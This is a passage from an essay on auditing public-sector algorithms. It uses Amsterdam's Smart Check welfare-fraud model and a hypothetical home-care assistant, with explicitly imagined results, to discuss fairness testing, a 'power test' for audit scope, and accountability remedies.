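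In mid-2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

The increase probably happened because the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. Raising the cut-off would have been easy, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

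Chance may account for part of it, but the percentages were published without margins of error. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from about 0.9 to 1.6. Paul de Koning, the city's project manager, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted more time for testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

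The people the model would score had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, through the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council heard about the plan in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age. But in March 2022, before the first bias test, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end.

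It called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The arithmetic supports this concern. If 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent and the model flags 70, at least 40 of the flagged applications are not fraudulent, though some may contain mistakes that matter.

No bias test could have answered that objection. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. The city's research site, Open Research Amsterdam, reports that the Participation Council "provided valuable input" but doesn't mention that it wanted the project to end. In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council, saying that the participation system was not working properly. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) doesn't mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the two were connected.

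Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected before the pilot. He argued that correcting a bias against migrants in general could leave a bias against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, that would be hard to find. He was right that correcting bias between two groups doesn't correct it between others, but Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that this is equally true of caseworkers. Stopping the pilot returned applicants to a process that the city's own tests had found biased. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases and has postponed it several times.

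The tests showed that the correction had made things worse for parents, which applicants had no way of knowing. But they couldn't establish whether the city should be ranking applicants by suspicion at all, a question raised in the consultation. The city had both kinds of evidence, but only the test results could stop the project. It could have saved a good deal of money by answering the Participation Council's objection in 2022, before it built anything more.

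### The power test

A proposal from August 2026 would make auditors ask about the purpose of a system as well as its performance. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn of "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an audit then gives the result an air of authority. Nobody has to intend this. To prevent it, they want auditors to ask four questions:

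- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider, including not using AI?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract, and can the institution leave?
- Who gets the benefits, and who bears the errors and the extra work?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected in time?

Amsterdam would have done well on control, since the city built the model itself and gave journalists several versions of it, but badly on the definition of the problem. Elected city councillors learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. The Participation Council could advise on the project but couldn't reject it.

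Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors shouldn't replace legislators, but they argue that a system's objective is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical detail protects it from scrutiny. This is a convincing reply to the objection that auditors should examine systems and leave policy to politicians, as long as the auditor only reports who made the choice and how. An auditor who said the council should spend more on care would be going too far.

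A more practical weakness of the proposal is that its questions don't define failure, so a council could answer all four at length and change nothing. The home-care auditor could fix this by turning the questions into criteria. For example, the system fails if the council has no record of considering any alternative before signing the contract, or can't leave the supplier without losing its clients' records.

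### A one-page finding

Diakopoulos notes that strong audits are clear about the questions they asked, the thresholds they used and the limits of their data. The home-care auditor's finding, with imagined results, could fit all of this on a page:

| | Finding |
|---|---|
| Scope | The allocation software and chat assistant, in the versions used from January to September, and the staff who act on their output |
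| Fairness | Met. Clients in the poorer half of town got 0.6 hours a week less than clients with the same need in the richer half. The true gap probably lies between 1.7 hours less and 0.5 hours more. High confidence that it is below the two-hour limit, but a gap of one hour is possible |
| Wellbeing | Not met. Loneliness rose by 0.2 points more among users than among people still waiting, well below the one-point limit. But six of 20 interviewees had fewer visitors because of the assistant, and the limit was five. High confidence that this happens, low confidence about how often |
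| Care | Not met. Clients reported 31 falls to the assistant, and nobody responded to two of them the same day, both Sundays. Three of the 40 clients phoned said the response didn't help, which is within the limit. High confidence about reported falls, none about unreported ones |
| Control | Not met. The council has no record of considering an alternative, and it first consulted clients two months after signing the contract |
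| Not examined | People who never applied for care, the language model underlying the assistant, and whether the council spends enough on care |
| Response due | Sunday cover within seven days, and a written answer to every failed criterion within 30 days |

The wellbeing result shows why an audit needs rules for handling conflicting evidence before the results come in. The survey and the interviews can both be right even though they seem to conflict, because a client can lose a visitor without feeling lonelier, especially if she enjoys the assistant. The criterion listed both kinds of evidence in advance, so the council can't now dismiss the interviews as anecdotes. A short follow-up survey could show how many clients have lost visitors.

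### From the finding to a remedy

An audit finding has no effect until someone has to answer it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) divides accountability into a forum's ability to demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction, and argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun finds all three in Magna Carta, which in 1215 let 25 English barons hold the king to account. Any four of them could bring him a complaint, and the charter authorised force if he did nothing. Kun adds that sanctions are meant to improve future behaviour, so the process should end with a change to the system.

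In the home-care example, the forum is the council's scrutiny committee. The head of the care department should have to accept or dispute each failure in writing, name the official who will fix it and say by when. The committee should then question the department head and the official in public, with the auditor and some clients present. A client may know that the promised Sunday officer covers three towns, which would not be clear from the written reply.

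The committee also needs some power to enforce its conclusions. In England, a scrutiny committee can require the council's leaders to respond to its report within two months, but it can't overrule them. The contract could add stronger sanctions, such as letting the council withhold payment or suspend the assistant if the supplier misses a deadline, but these would work only against the supplier. If the council is at fault, clients would have to turn to an ombudsman, the courts or the voters.

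Metcalf and colleagues argue that the public must be able to hold the forum accountable too, because regulators tend to drift towards the priorities of the organisations they oversee. Residents could do this only if the committee published the finding and the department's reply. Metcalf and colleagues also point out that companies have an incentive to stay ignorant of harm, because they may be liable for dangers they knew about. The contract should therefore treat a failure to measure something as seriously as a bad result.

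Old claims need correcting as well. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the city's statement from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers did.

Individual clients shouldn't have to wait for the next audit. A client whose hours fall should be able to see the facts the software used, correct them and speak to someone with the authority to change the decision. She should keep her old hours until that person decides. If her appeal succeeds because the software misread her diagnosis, the council should check the cases of every other client with the same diagnosis, because otherwise only people with the energy to appeal will get their hours back.

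Ragnedda and Ruiu want regulators to require a new assessment after a material change to a system or a serious incident. The contract has to define both terms, or the supplier could call any change minor. For the home-care system, material changes could include a new language model, a new allocation formula, a new group of clients or fewer staff reading the alerts. A serious incident could be a death or a hospital admission after an unanswered message.

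A full audit after every small update would cost too much. The auditor could instead rerun the paired applications and the clients' own test messages, which might take a day, and investigate further only if the results change. A correction made in response to an audit needs closer scrutiny. Amsterdam's corrected model passed its main fairness test but then showed the opposite bias on live applications. Before the council declares its Sunday problem solved, the auditor should check what happened to the next clients who reported a fall on a Sunday.
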